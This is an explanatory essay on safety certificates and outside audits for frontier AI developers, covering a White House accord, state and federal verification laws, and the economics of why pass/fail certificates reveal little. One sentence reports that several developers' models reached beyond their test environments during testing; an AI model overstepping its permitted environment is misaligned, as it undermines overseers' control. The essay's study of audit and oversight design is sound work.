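# What a safety certificate reveals when every frontier AI developer holds one

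## Safety certificates and the audits planned for AI developers

A safety certificate is a public statement by an outside body that a company meets a stated standard. Lifts, ships and hospitals have had them for generations. During 2026, lawmakers and companies in the United States began to plan something like them for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor before the year ends. Suppose all six receive favourable reports and announce them. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could not tell from the verdicts alone which company is the safest, because the verdicts are the same. It may still learn that none of the six fell below whatever level the auditors demanded, which is useful.

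A restaurant inspection has all the parts of such a scheme. Suppose a town inspector scores every kitchen out of 100 and gives a window sticker to each one that scores at least 70. The sticker is the certificate, and the inspector's office is the certifier, the body that awards it. In the AI schemes, the certifier is an auditor, or the firm that employs one, and examines the developer's own evidence. The score of 70 is the bar, the lowest measured level that earns a pass. If the inspector visits 40 kitchens and 38 get the sticker, the pass rate is 95%. Kitchens scoring 71 and 98 get identical stickers, although the inspector knows both scores. A certifier that reports fewer categories than it has measured is using coarse grading, and pass/fail is the coarsest form.

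It also matters what the inspector checks. She can do a process audit, which establishes that a firm follows stated procedures, by checking that the cooks write down the fridge temperature twice a day. Or she can measure a result by counting the customers who fall ill. Most of the audits now planned for AI developers are process audits or something similar.

The sticker can show a diner that a kitchen meets a minimum standard and how it compares with others. Any kitchen with a sticker scored at least 70 on the day of the visit. But this sticker only distinguishes the 38 kitchens that have it from the two that do not, and it shows no differences among the 38. A certificate can provide one of these kinds of information well and the other not at all, so they need separate names. Floor information is what an outsider learns about the worst risk that any holder can have. Differentiating information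 is what an outsider learns about how the holders differ in risk.

Making kitchens cleaner is different from both of these. If every cook in town scrubs the floor because the inspector is coming, the food may well be safer, but diners still can't use the stickers to choose between restaurants. The score is also different from the confidence it deserves, which auditors call the assurance level. A ten-minute visit and a two-day visit can both end in a score of 85.

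### The White House accord

The promise to hire auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (SpaceX in later accounts) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which is better known for its chips than for its models.

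Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control. First, it monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not break into technical systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen. The wording about break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond the test environment during tests.

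None of this is law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to convene the independent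 board committee to review compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord has no rule on who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap she describes is easy to see. In her example, a developer and the evaluator it hires agree on a narrow scope, and the evaluator tests only that and writes a favourable report. Customers could then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. To avoid that mistake, the hospital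 in the opening case would need to know what each of the six auditors had left out.

There is no common standard yet. The January standards are internal, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards and best practices but have set no deadline. According to Mascellino, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. A customer would see it only if the company chose to publish it.

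### State laws

Several states have started from a different idea, the independent verification organisation, or IVO. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version in which the state decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify developers against those outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a variant he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters reason that legislators understand AI systems less well than the laboratories do and that rules written in advance go out of date, whereas private verifiers work more closely with the technology and face competition that pushes them to do better. Developers would typically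 choose and pay their own verifier, which is LawAI's main objection.

Connecticut has taken the idea furthest. Its omnibus AI law, passed in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a developer defend itself against a lawsuit but would not protect it completely.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, instead requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Act has rules on what auditors may see, how long records must be kept and what developers must publish. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's language, so it is well placed to describe the Act but not neutral about it. Developers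 must also write, publish and annually update a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

The framework requirement follows SB 53, a 2025 California law that also inspired a similar law in New York. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains, the idea is for the state to trust developers, who hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and to give public bodies the power to verify their claims. Checking whether a developer follows its own published framework is a clear example of a process audit.

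California's next step, SB 813, became law in September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August and that the governor approved it on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its companion, AB 1405, as Chapter 178 on the same day. These records contradict LawAI's August 2026 report that SB 813 had failed that session. By October, Transparency Coalition was counting both bills among the year's new laws.

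The proposal LawAI described did die, however. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that the bill's first version would have set up private certifying bodies under the state attorney general and given developers civil immunity for harms caused by models those bodies had certified. A later draft weakened the immunity to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and would also have required the certifying body to decertify a model that no longer met its requirements. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. The version that came back in 2026 and passed has no liability shield.

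The enacted SB 813 is mostly about independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs, with working groups to help identify standards. Each designated IVO will report once a year to the agency and the Legislature. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says the framework is voluntary and that IVOs will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

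AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) treats as the other half of the package. The same agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be building its own auditing regime before national and international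 standards had settled.

Virginia is still studying how to license IVOs. Its HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a method, and a bill could follow early in 2027.

### The federal bill and the industry's own plan

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would make verification compulsory nationwide for the largest frontier developers, requiring them to retain licensed IVOs that would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The June discussion draft that preceded the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), already paired independent verification with transparency rules and whistleblower protection. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026)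 describes the act as a requirement to embed outside evaluators in the development process, which would bring them in well before a model is finished.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. In the same weeks, Amodei wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies to verify their safety practices, and Musk suggested that rival developers, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release.

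None of the schemes on this list gives a grade, and only Connecticut's gives a pass. The Illinois entries are based on Transparency Coalition's summary, and the Connecticut and federal bill entries are based on LawAI's.

| Scheme | What comes out | Who sees it | Can a developer fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor's report | The company's board committee | The auditor can report faults, but there is no common bar |
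| Connecticut pilot (law) | A pass | Courts, and anyone to whom the holder shows it | Yes; without the certificate, no help in court |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yearly audit report | The public, as far as the publication rules reach | By skipping the audit; no pass mark for the audit itself |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Assessments, plus a yearly report from each IVO | The state agency and the Legislature see the yearly report | No bar for developers; auditors must register |
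| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audit report | Federal overseers | By not retaining an IVO; no pass mark for the audit itself |
| Virginia HB 797 (study) | Nothing yet | – | – |
| Industry standards body (talks) | Tests before release, in a form still open | Undecided | Undecided |

What happens after a developer gets a bad result is a separate question from whether it can get one. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include measurement standards, a requirement to fix deficiencies, and channels for telling the outsiders concerned about a failed check.

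## How much a pass tells when every developer passes

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that a risky developer would have been less likely to get one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is easiest to use with odds. If the odds that a developer is safe are 2 to 1, the probability is two in three. The rule is then a single multiplication:

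odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe developer passes divided by the chance that a risky one does. If both are certain to pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a developer is safe.

If safe developers pass 95% of the time and risky ones 80%, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19. A hospital that thought a supplier equally likely to be safe or risky would, after the pass, think it 54% likely to be safe. Doctors use the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests, and *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives eye specialists a rough scale for it. A ratio above 10 is large and often conclusive, and one between 1 and 2 is minimal. In one of the paper's examples, a glaucoma scan comes out positive for 60% of patients with the disease and 3% of those without it, a ratio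 of 20. For a pass to have that ratio, an audit would have to fail at least 95% of risky developers.

A failure in the lenient audit would be much stronger evidence than a pass. Safe developers fail it 5% of the time and risky ones 20%, so a failure divides the odds that a developer is safe by four and lowers the hospital's estimate of that probability from 50% to 20%.

Evidence from passes can also add up over the years, but slowly. It would take 14 passes to multiply the odds by 10, assuming each audit is independent of the last. An auditor who uses the same method every year will miss the same things each time, so those audits aren't independent.

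### Six developers

In an invented example, six developers' yearly risks of a serious incident are 0.5%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 8% and 8%. The hospital knows these figures but not which developer has which, so its best estimate for any one developer is the average, 3.5%.

Suppose an auditor measures every developer's risk correctly and passes any developer whose risk is 10% or lower. All six pass, so the hospital's estimate for each is still 3.5%. The riskiest developers hold the same certificate as the safest, though they are 16 times as risky.

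With the bar at 3%, the four developers that pass have an average risk of 1.25%, and the two that fail are at 8%. A hospital that picks any certificate holder cuts its expected risk by almost two-thirds, but it would need three grades to tell a 0.5% developer from a 2% one.

| What the auditor reports | Outcome | Hospital's estimate of yearly risk | Information about risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
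| Pass/fail, bar at 10% | Six pass | 3.5% for all | 0 bits |
| Pass/fail, bar at 3% | Four pass, two fail | 1.25% for a pass, 8% for a fail | 0.92 bits |
| Pass/fail, bar at 1% | Two pass, four fail | 0.5% for a pass, 5% for a fail | 0.92 bits |
| Three grades | Two in each grade | 0.5%, 2% or 8% | 1.58 bits |

The last column relies on entropy, which is how information theory measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

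H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Before the audit, the hospital faces three equally likely risk classes, which makes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The information in a report is the amount by which it reduces that figure on average. With the bar at 3%, a fail leaves no uncertainty, because only the 8% class fails. A pass leaves two equally likely classes, which is 1 bit. Two-thirds of the developers pass, so the average uncertainty left is 0.667 bits and the report has supplied 0.918.

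Bits measure how finely a report sorts developers, not how useful the sorting is. Bars at 3% and 1% both supply 0.92 bits, but a hospital choosing a supplier would prefer the 1% bar, since every certificate holder would then be at 0.5%. A regulator trying to find the two dangerous developers would prefer the 3% bar.

### The limit set by the pass rate

A pass/fail result can't supply more information than there was uncertainty about the result itself. If p is the pass rate, the most it can carry is

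H = −(p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p))

per developer. That is 1 bit when half the developers pass, 0.29 bits when 95% do, 0.08 bits at 99% and nothing at 100%. The town inspector's stickers, with their 95% pass rate, carried at most 0.29 bits per kitchen, however carefully she had scored them.

Most tests provide much less information than the limit allows because they pass some risky developers and fail some safe ones. Suppose half the developers are safe and half are risky, and the lenient audit passes 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the risky ones. The overall pass rate is 87.5%, which would allow up to 0.54 bits, but the audit provides only 0.04 bits.

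Every developer may pass in a given year even if each could have failed. If each of six developers has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, all six will pass in about three years out of four. Ten such years in a row would be much harder to explain, since the chance of that is under 5%.

### What a universal pass still shows

Now suppose the hospital doesn't know the developers' risks and fears that one of the six might be at 20%. If the test is sound and the bar is at 10%, a pass by all six rules that out. This is floor information, which the likelihood ratio also reflects. The ratio is 1 between a developer at 0.5% and one at 8%, because both pass, and infinite between one at 8% and one at 20%, because the developer at 20% never passes.

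All of this depends on the test being sound. If a developer at 20% had an 80% chance of passing, the floor would be weak too.

A universal pass can also help a customer compare the six holders with a developer outside the scheme. The holders are at 10% or below, while the outsider could be above or below that. How much lower the customer should rate the outsider depends on why it has no certificate. A developer that applied and failed is above 10%, but one that never applied may have been too small to pay for an audit.

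In June 2026, all 32 of the largest American banks passed the annual test run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The test estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, measured here as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by their riskiness. The legal minimum is 4.5%, plus buffers that vary by bank. The imagined recession had unemployment at 10%, house prices down 30% and the stock market down 58% (Sweet, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*).

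Someone who heard only that would know the minimum every bank met, but not how the banks differed. The Federal Reserve also publishes the scores, which in its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) range from 6.7% for First Citizens to 32.2% for Charles Schwab, with a median of 10.3%. If the minimum had been 10%, 13 banks would have failed on the same scores, and the pass-or-fail results alone would have given 0.97 bits of information per bank. A higher ratio doesn't always mean a better-run bank, since part of the spread comes from the different businesses the banks are in, but depositors and investors can still use the scores to compare banks.

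### Three reasons why everyone might pass

When every developer passes, they may all be safe, or the bar may be low. The test may also miss the danger, so that a developer can do well on everything the auditor examines and still be risky.

People read the bank results in the first two ways. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in its announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that the results "underscore the strength of the banking system". Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered whether the tests were stressful enough. S&P Global (2026) gave his doubt some support, observing that the scenarios and assumptions looked easier than those of 2024. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed the result, the cleanest in six years, to an interest-rate assumption in the scenario and reported no improvement in the quality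 of the banks' loans. Sweet (2025), in *Big banks all pass the Fed's less vigorous stress tests*, had already called the previous year's test, which all 22 banks passed, "notably less vigorous" than earlier ones. These critics could make their case because the Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios, since the passes alone gave no evidence of how hard the tests were.

Tests in computer security have missed serious flaws. Governments that buy firewalls and routers rely on certificates under the Common Criteria, a standard that more than thirty countries recognise. Patel, who used to evaluate products at an accredited laboratory, explains in *SoK* (2026) that the vendor writes the document defining what the laboratory will examine. If the vendor draws the boundary too tightly, the certificate leaves out features that customers depend on. Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified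 at high assurance levels, and one team defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. Patel doesn't estimate how often such things happen, so the cases show only that a certified product can have a serious flaw. The laboratory may still have properly examined everything inside the boundary.

Each of these three causes makes a universal pass almost certain, so the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1, and an outsider can't use the pass to distinguish them. An outsider who thought a low bar twice as likely as universal safety beforehand should still think so afterwards.

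A universal pass does count against a fourth possibility, that a demanding test was working properly on developers of mixed quality. Suppose an outsider thought each of six developers had an independent two-in-three chance of passing such a test. All six would then pass only 9% of the time. If she had also allowed a 5% chance that the test would pass anyone, the universal pass should raise that to 37%. Any chance she had given to all six being safe would rise by the same factor, so she has reason to be more hopeful about the developers and more suspicious of the test.

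Past a certain point, further agreement can even lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this for police line-ups. In the model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are faulty, for example because the stand-ins look nothing like the description, and in those line-ups witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes a faulty line-up more likely. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The parallel isn't exact, because the witnesses all judge one suspect while the audits cover six developers,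 but auditors who share a method can likewise all be misled by the same fault in it.

### What would tell the causes apart

Four kinds of further evidence would help.

| Further evidence | If all are safe | If the bar is low | If the test misses the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores behind the passes | High for everyone | Spread out, some of them poor | May look excellent |
| Past failures and repairs | Real faults, found and then fixed | Few failures, even where developers plainly differ | Repairs only to things the test covers |
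| Retest by another body with its own method | Confirms the result | A stricter bar fails some holders | Finds faults the first auditor never looked for |
| Later incidents | Few | More among the low scorers | Little connection with the scores |

The scores are the easiest of these to publish, since the auditor already has them. They can show that the pass mark is low, as they do for the banks. But they come from the same test as the passes, so they are little help if that test measures the wrong things. The most direct check on that is a retest by another body, provided it doesn't copy the first one's method.

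The final pass rate leaves out earlier failures and repairs, so they are easy to overlook. If four of the six developers failed at first, repaired the faults and passed a month later, the public would see six certificates, as if the auditor had never failed anyone. A record of those failures and repairs would show that the standard was high enough to fail some developers and that the test could find real faults, though not that it found all of them.

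Customers care about incidents, but incidents are rare. Even with two developers at 8%, the six in the example would have no serious incident in about 80% of years.

Under the White House accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so an outsider may see none of this. Under Common Criteria, the laboratory's detailed technical report also goes unpublished.

### A badge that fewer rivals held

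Shoppers seem to value a certificate less when it is common. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied eBay's "Top Rated Seller" badge, introduced on its British site in 2009 with stricter criteria than the previous badge. Sellers needed at least 98% positive feedback, an average of 4.6 out of 5 on buyers' detailed ratings, and almost no very low ratings. The criteria were the same in every product category, and eBay checked each seller once a month.

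Good sellers would probably sell more even without a badge, so comparing badged sellers with unbadged ones would exaggerate the badge's effect. In a 2014 working paper, Elfenbein and colleagues avoided this by comparing listings within 1.6 million groups. In each group, one seller offered the same item at the same price, sometimes with the badge and sometimes without. The data covered nearly 23,000 sellers and more than 8,000 categories. They also accounted for how often eBay showed each listing to shoppers, because the badge could improve a listing's place in the search results.

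Without the badge, a listing had a 27% chance of selling. The badge raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, or about 7%. Buyers would pay £0.89 more for the median item if the seller had the badge. The effect was a third smaller in categories where 31% of listings carried the badge than in those where 14% did. When the researchers divided the categories into four groups by how common the badge was, its effect was 2.5 times as large in the group where it was rarest as in the one where it was most common.

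Sellers were also less likely to make a sale when more of their rivals had badges. A rise of 10 percentage points in a category's share of badged listings cut an unbadged seller's chance of a sale by 0.4 points and a badged seller's by 0.7. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) models two competing sellers, including the extreme case in which certification conveys no information. Buyers will then pay the same to either seller, and price competition drives profits to zero.

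A badge can lose value even when its criteria stay the same, because its value depends on how good the sellers without it are. In the model that Elfenbein and colleagues use, the badge is never wrong. Suppose good sellers complete 99% of sales properly and poor ones 90%, and eBay identifies and badges half of the good ones. If a fifth of the sellers in a category are good, a buyer can expect an unbadged seller to complete 91% of sales properly, so a badged seller is better by 8 percentage points. If four-fifths are good, the figure for unbadged sellers rises to 96%, and the difference falls to 3 points. The difference shrinks towards zero as the whole category becomes good. A safety certificate can therefore become less useful to buyers because the market has become safer, even if the standard for earning it is not low.

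Badges were far from universal in these categories, so the study can't show directly what happens when every seller has one. The researchers' straight-line fit puts the badge's effect at zero once 65% of listings carry it, but that share is well beyond most of their data. They also measured what people bought, not whether the badged sellers deserved the extra trade.

Buyers on eBay seem to notice when a badge measures the wrong thing. eBay later dropped most buyer reports from the badge's criteria and used its own administrative records. *Designing Quality Certificates* found that after that change, buyers valued the badge more in markets where those records agreed more closely with what buyers reported. An eBay shopper finds out within days whether the parcel has arrived and what is in it, but a hospital that buys an AI system could wait years for a serious incident to give it any evidence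 about the certificate.

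## Why certifiers report only pass or fail

An auditor that has scored six developers could publish the scores at little extra cost, and the safest developers ought to want it to. An old argument in economics implies that sellers will disclose everything voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that may contain up to 100 apples. He can be vague about the number but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If he promises at least six, the buyer concludes that there are only six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he gives the exact number.

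Economists call this unravelling. Take again six developers with yearly risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 8% and 8%, and suppose each can prove its figure for free. While all of them are silent, customers assume each has the average risk, 3.5%. The two safest therefore gain by disclosing their figures. That raises the average of the silent four to 5%, so the two at 2% also gain by disclosing. Customers then know that any developer still silent has a risk of 8%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result independently. In his model, buyers adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The result requires that disclosure cost nothing and that buyers notice when a seller is withholding information.

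Markets seldom unravel completely. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats this as a fact to explain. Several of the unravelling argument's assumptions are easy to doubt.

Buyers often can't check what a seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's statement that its model is safe is more like the doctor's boast.

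Proving safety also costs money. W. Kip Viscusi described in 1978 how the safest firm in an industry gets a certificate first, which lowers expectations of the rest and pushes the next safest to follow. Guerra (2001) recounts in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* that the process stops when a certificate would cost the next firm more than it brings in.

A seller may also have no evidence to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if buyers think this is possible, sellers with bad results can stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers with no results. Frontier developers don't fully know the risks of their own models, so a developer that stays silent may have no evidence to report.

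Buyers may not be suspicious enough when results are withheld, either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good results and withheld bad ones. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, which a hospital buying an AI system would seldom have.

Silence isn't always a bad sign, though. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also tended not to disclose them. Hotz and Xiao show that when a product has several attributes that buyers value differently, firms may stay silent even if disclosure is free.

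### A certifier that reveals nothing

Sellers who can't prove their own quality need a certifier, which then decides how much the public learns. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) worked out how much a certifier would reveal if it had no competitors and sought only profit.

Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, with the riskiest developer at 0 and the safest at 1, and that each seller knows its own. The game has five steps:

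1. The certifier announces a flat fee and a rule for what it will publish, and commits itself to both.
2. Each seller decides whether to pay.
3. The certifier measures the quality of those that pay, perfectly and at no cost.
4. Buyers see who paid, along with whatever the rule allows the certifier to publish.
5. Buyers bid against each other, so each product sells for its expected quality.

Suppose first that the certifier publishes exact quality. For some cut-off x, sellers above x pay and sellers below it don't. Uncertified products then sell for the average quality below the cut-off, x/2. A seller exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so x − fee = x/2, which makes x twice the fee. The certifier's income per seller in the market is therefore

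fee × (1 − 2 × fee)

which is highest at a fee of 0.25. Half the sellers pay, and the income is 0.125.

Now suppose the certifier charges 0.5 and gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst possible quality, so its product sells for 0. A certified product sells for 0.5, the average quality of all sellers. After the fee, a certified seller is left with 0, the same as without a certificate, and a fee slightly below 0.5 makes paying strictly better. All sellers therefore pay, and the certifier earns 0.5, four times as much as before. The certifier knows every seller's exact quality, but buyers learn nothing about it from the certificate.

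The buyers' harsh presumption can be correct, as it is in the benchmark where only the seller at 0 goes without a certificate. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) uses a version of this result as that benchmark. Sellers pay for certificates only because the others do. They would have been better off had the certifier never existed, since each could then have sold for 0.5 and kept the money.

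A certifier reveals some information if some of the products on the market are dangerous. Suppose the value of products to buyers is spread evenly from −0.6 to 0.4, where a negative value means that a product does more harm than good. The average is −0.1, so without a certifier nobody buys anything. If a certifier passes every product above 0, those products are worth 0.2 on average, and it can charge 0.2 for each pass. Moving the bar in either direction would reduce its income, because a lower bar would let in harmful products and a higher one would turn away paying customers whose products have positive value. This is Lizzeri's result for a minimum standard, in which a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is high enough for trade to be worthwhile. Buyers learn that a certified product meets that standard, but not how it compares with other certified products.

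Lizzeri takes quality as given, so his model is about what a certificate shows, not whether it makes anyone safer. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, sellers choose their quality, and a monopoly certifier issues noisy signals.

### What would make it reveal more

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer to publish exact quality for a fee of 0.1. A seller of quality 0.9 would then keep 0.8, compared with nothing under the monopolist. As the best sellers leave, the average quality behind the uninformative certificate falls, the next best follow, and the market unravels. But competition doesn't guarantee disclosure, because rivals could instead compete for the weaker sellers by asking less of them.

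Even a monopoly certifier may publish more than a pass if buyers have rough estimates of their own. In Guerra's model, it then publishes ranked levels, like hotel stars or bond ratings.

The flat fee matters too. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a monopolist free to charge according to the result can publish everything and earn just as much. In the example, it would charge 0.9 to the seller at 0.9 and 0.1 to the seller at 0.1, and still average 0.5. Regulators distrust fees that depend on the result because they give a rating agency a reason to inflate its ratings, and reformers have proposed flat fees paid in advance. In this model, however, requiring a flat fee leads a profit-seeking monopolist to publish less.

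Lizzeri's model assumes that sellers know their own quality exactly, which is unrealistic for frontier AI. In Celik and Strausz's model, a seller has only an estimate, and the certifier could run a test from which even the seller would learn something. A monopoly certifier does best by revealing everything that sellers already believe about themselves, while limiting the new information that its tests produce. It can reveal those beliefs by selling certificates at many prices, since the price a seller picks shows how confident it is. Better tests would create value, but a confident seller could then profit by posing as a less confident one and relying on the test to show that it is better. The certifier would have to give up income to prevent that. In the model's worked example, the certifier runs no informative test. If that carries over to AI, customers would learn what each developer thinks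 of its own safety, but little about whether the developer is right.

### Sellers who choose their own test

A certificate can end up reporting only a pass even without a monopolist. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models sellers who choose their own test, much as a developer and the auditor it hires can agree on the scope of an audit. A seller doesn't know its quality when it privately picks a test, and the test produces either a result or nothing. If the seller publishes a result, buyers learn which test it took. If it publishes nothing, buyers can't tell which test it used or whether it got a bad result or none, so they offer a price that allows for all these possibilities, called the nondisclosure price.

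The central result, the minimum principle, is that sellers end up using whichever test has the lowest price of silence. Suppose that average quality is 0.5 and that buyers expect everyone to use test A, for which the correct price of silence is 0.4. For test B it would be 0.3. A seller that used B openly would get 0.5 on average, as it would with any test, because buyers would price every outcome correctly. But a seller that secretly switches to B gets 0.4 when it stays silent, instead of the correct 0.3. This raises its average above 0.5, so other sellers switch too. Buyers come to expect B, and the switching stops only when no available test has a lower price of silence.

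Grades above a pass don't lower the price buyers will pay for a product with no published result, because that price depends only on the results that sellers hide. A pass/fail test with its bar set at that price therefore serves sellers as well as an exact score does. If the pass/fail test is also cheaper, or more likely to produce a result, it will take over the market.

To see where the bar ends up, let quality run evenly from 0 to 1 again, and suppose that a quarter of tests produce no result, regardless of quality. With a bar at x, the price of silence is the average quality of the sellers with no result and the sellers that failed:

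(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75x × x/2) / (0.25 + 0.75x)

The market's bar is the x that equals this price, one-third, so two-thirds of the tests that produce a result end in a pass. If only 1% of tests produced no result, the bar would drop to 0.09 and 91% of the rest would pass. More dependable testing lowers the bar because a developer without a pass can less plausibly blame a test that produced no result, and even a weak pass is better than none. When every test produces a result, the bar falls to its minimum and the certificate is as uninformative as Lizzeri's.

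A planner who wanted prices to match quality would set a higher bar. With the bar at one-third, certified products sell for 0.67 and the others for 0.33. A developer at 0.4 sells for 0.67, though its quality is much closer to 0.33. Failing developers like this one would bring their prices closer to their quality, and the best bar lies halfway between the two prices it produces. In this example the best bar is 0.58, which reduces the average squared error in buyers' estimates from 0.056 to 0.045. DeMarzo and colleagues also prove that where tests cost money, a minimum slightly above the market's bar would inform buyers better and reduce total spending on tests.

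A monopoly certifier sets a somewhat higher bar than the sellers would, because its fee keeps some of them from taking the test. In one of the paper's examples, the bar rises from 0.44 to 0.47 while the share of sellers tested drops from 47% to 30%.

Once the White House accord's signatories have all hired auditors, a developer will have fewer innocent explanations for having nothing to report, and this model implies that the standard for passing should drop. A developer with private reasons for confidence could still choose a harder test to set itself apart, as DeMarzo and colleagues find in an extension of the model.

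### When a vague grade tells the public more

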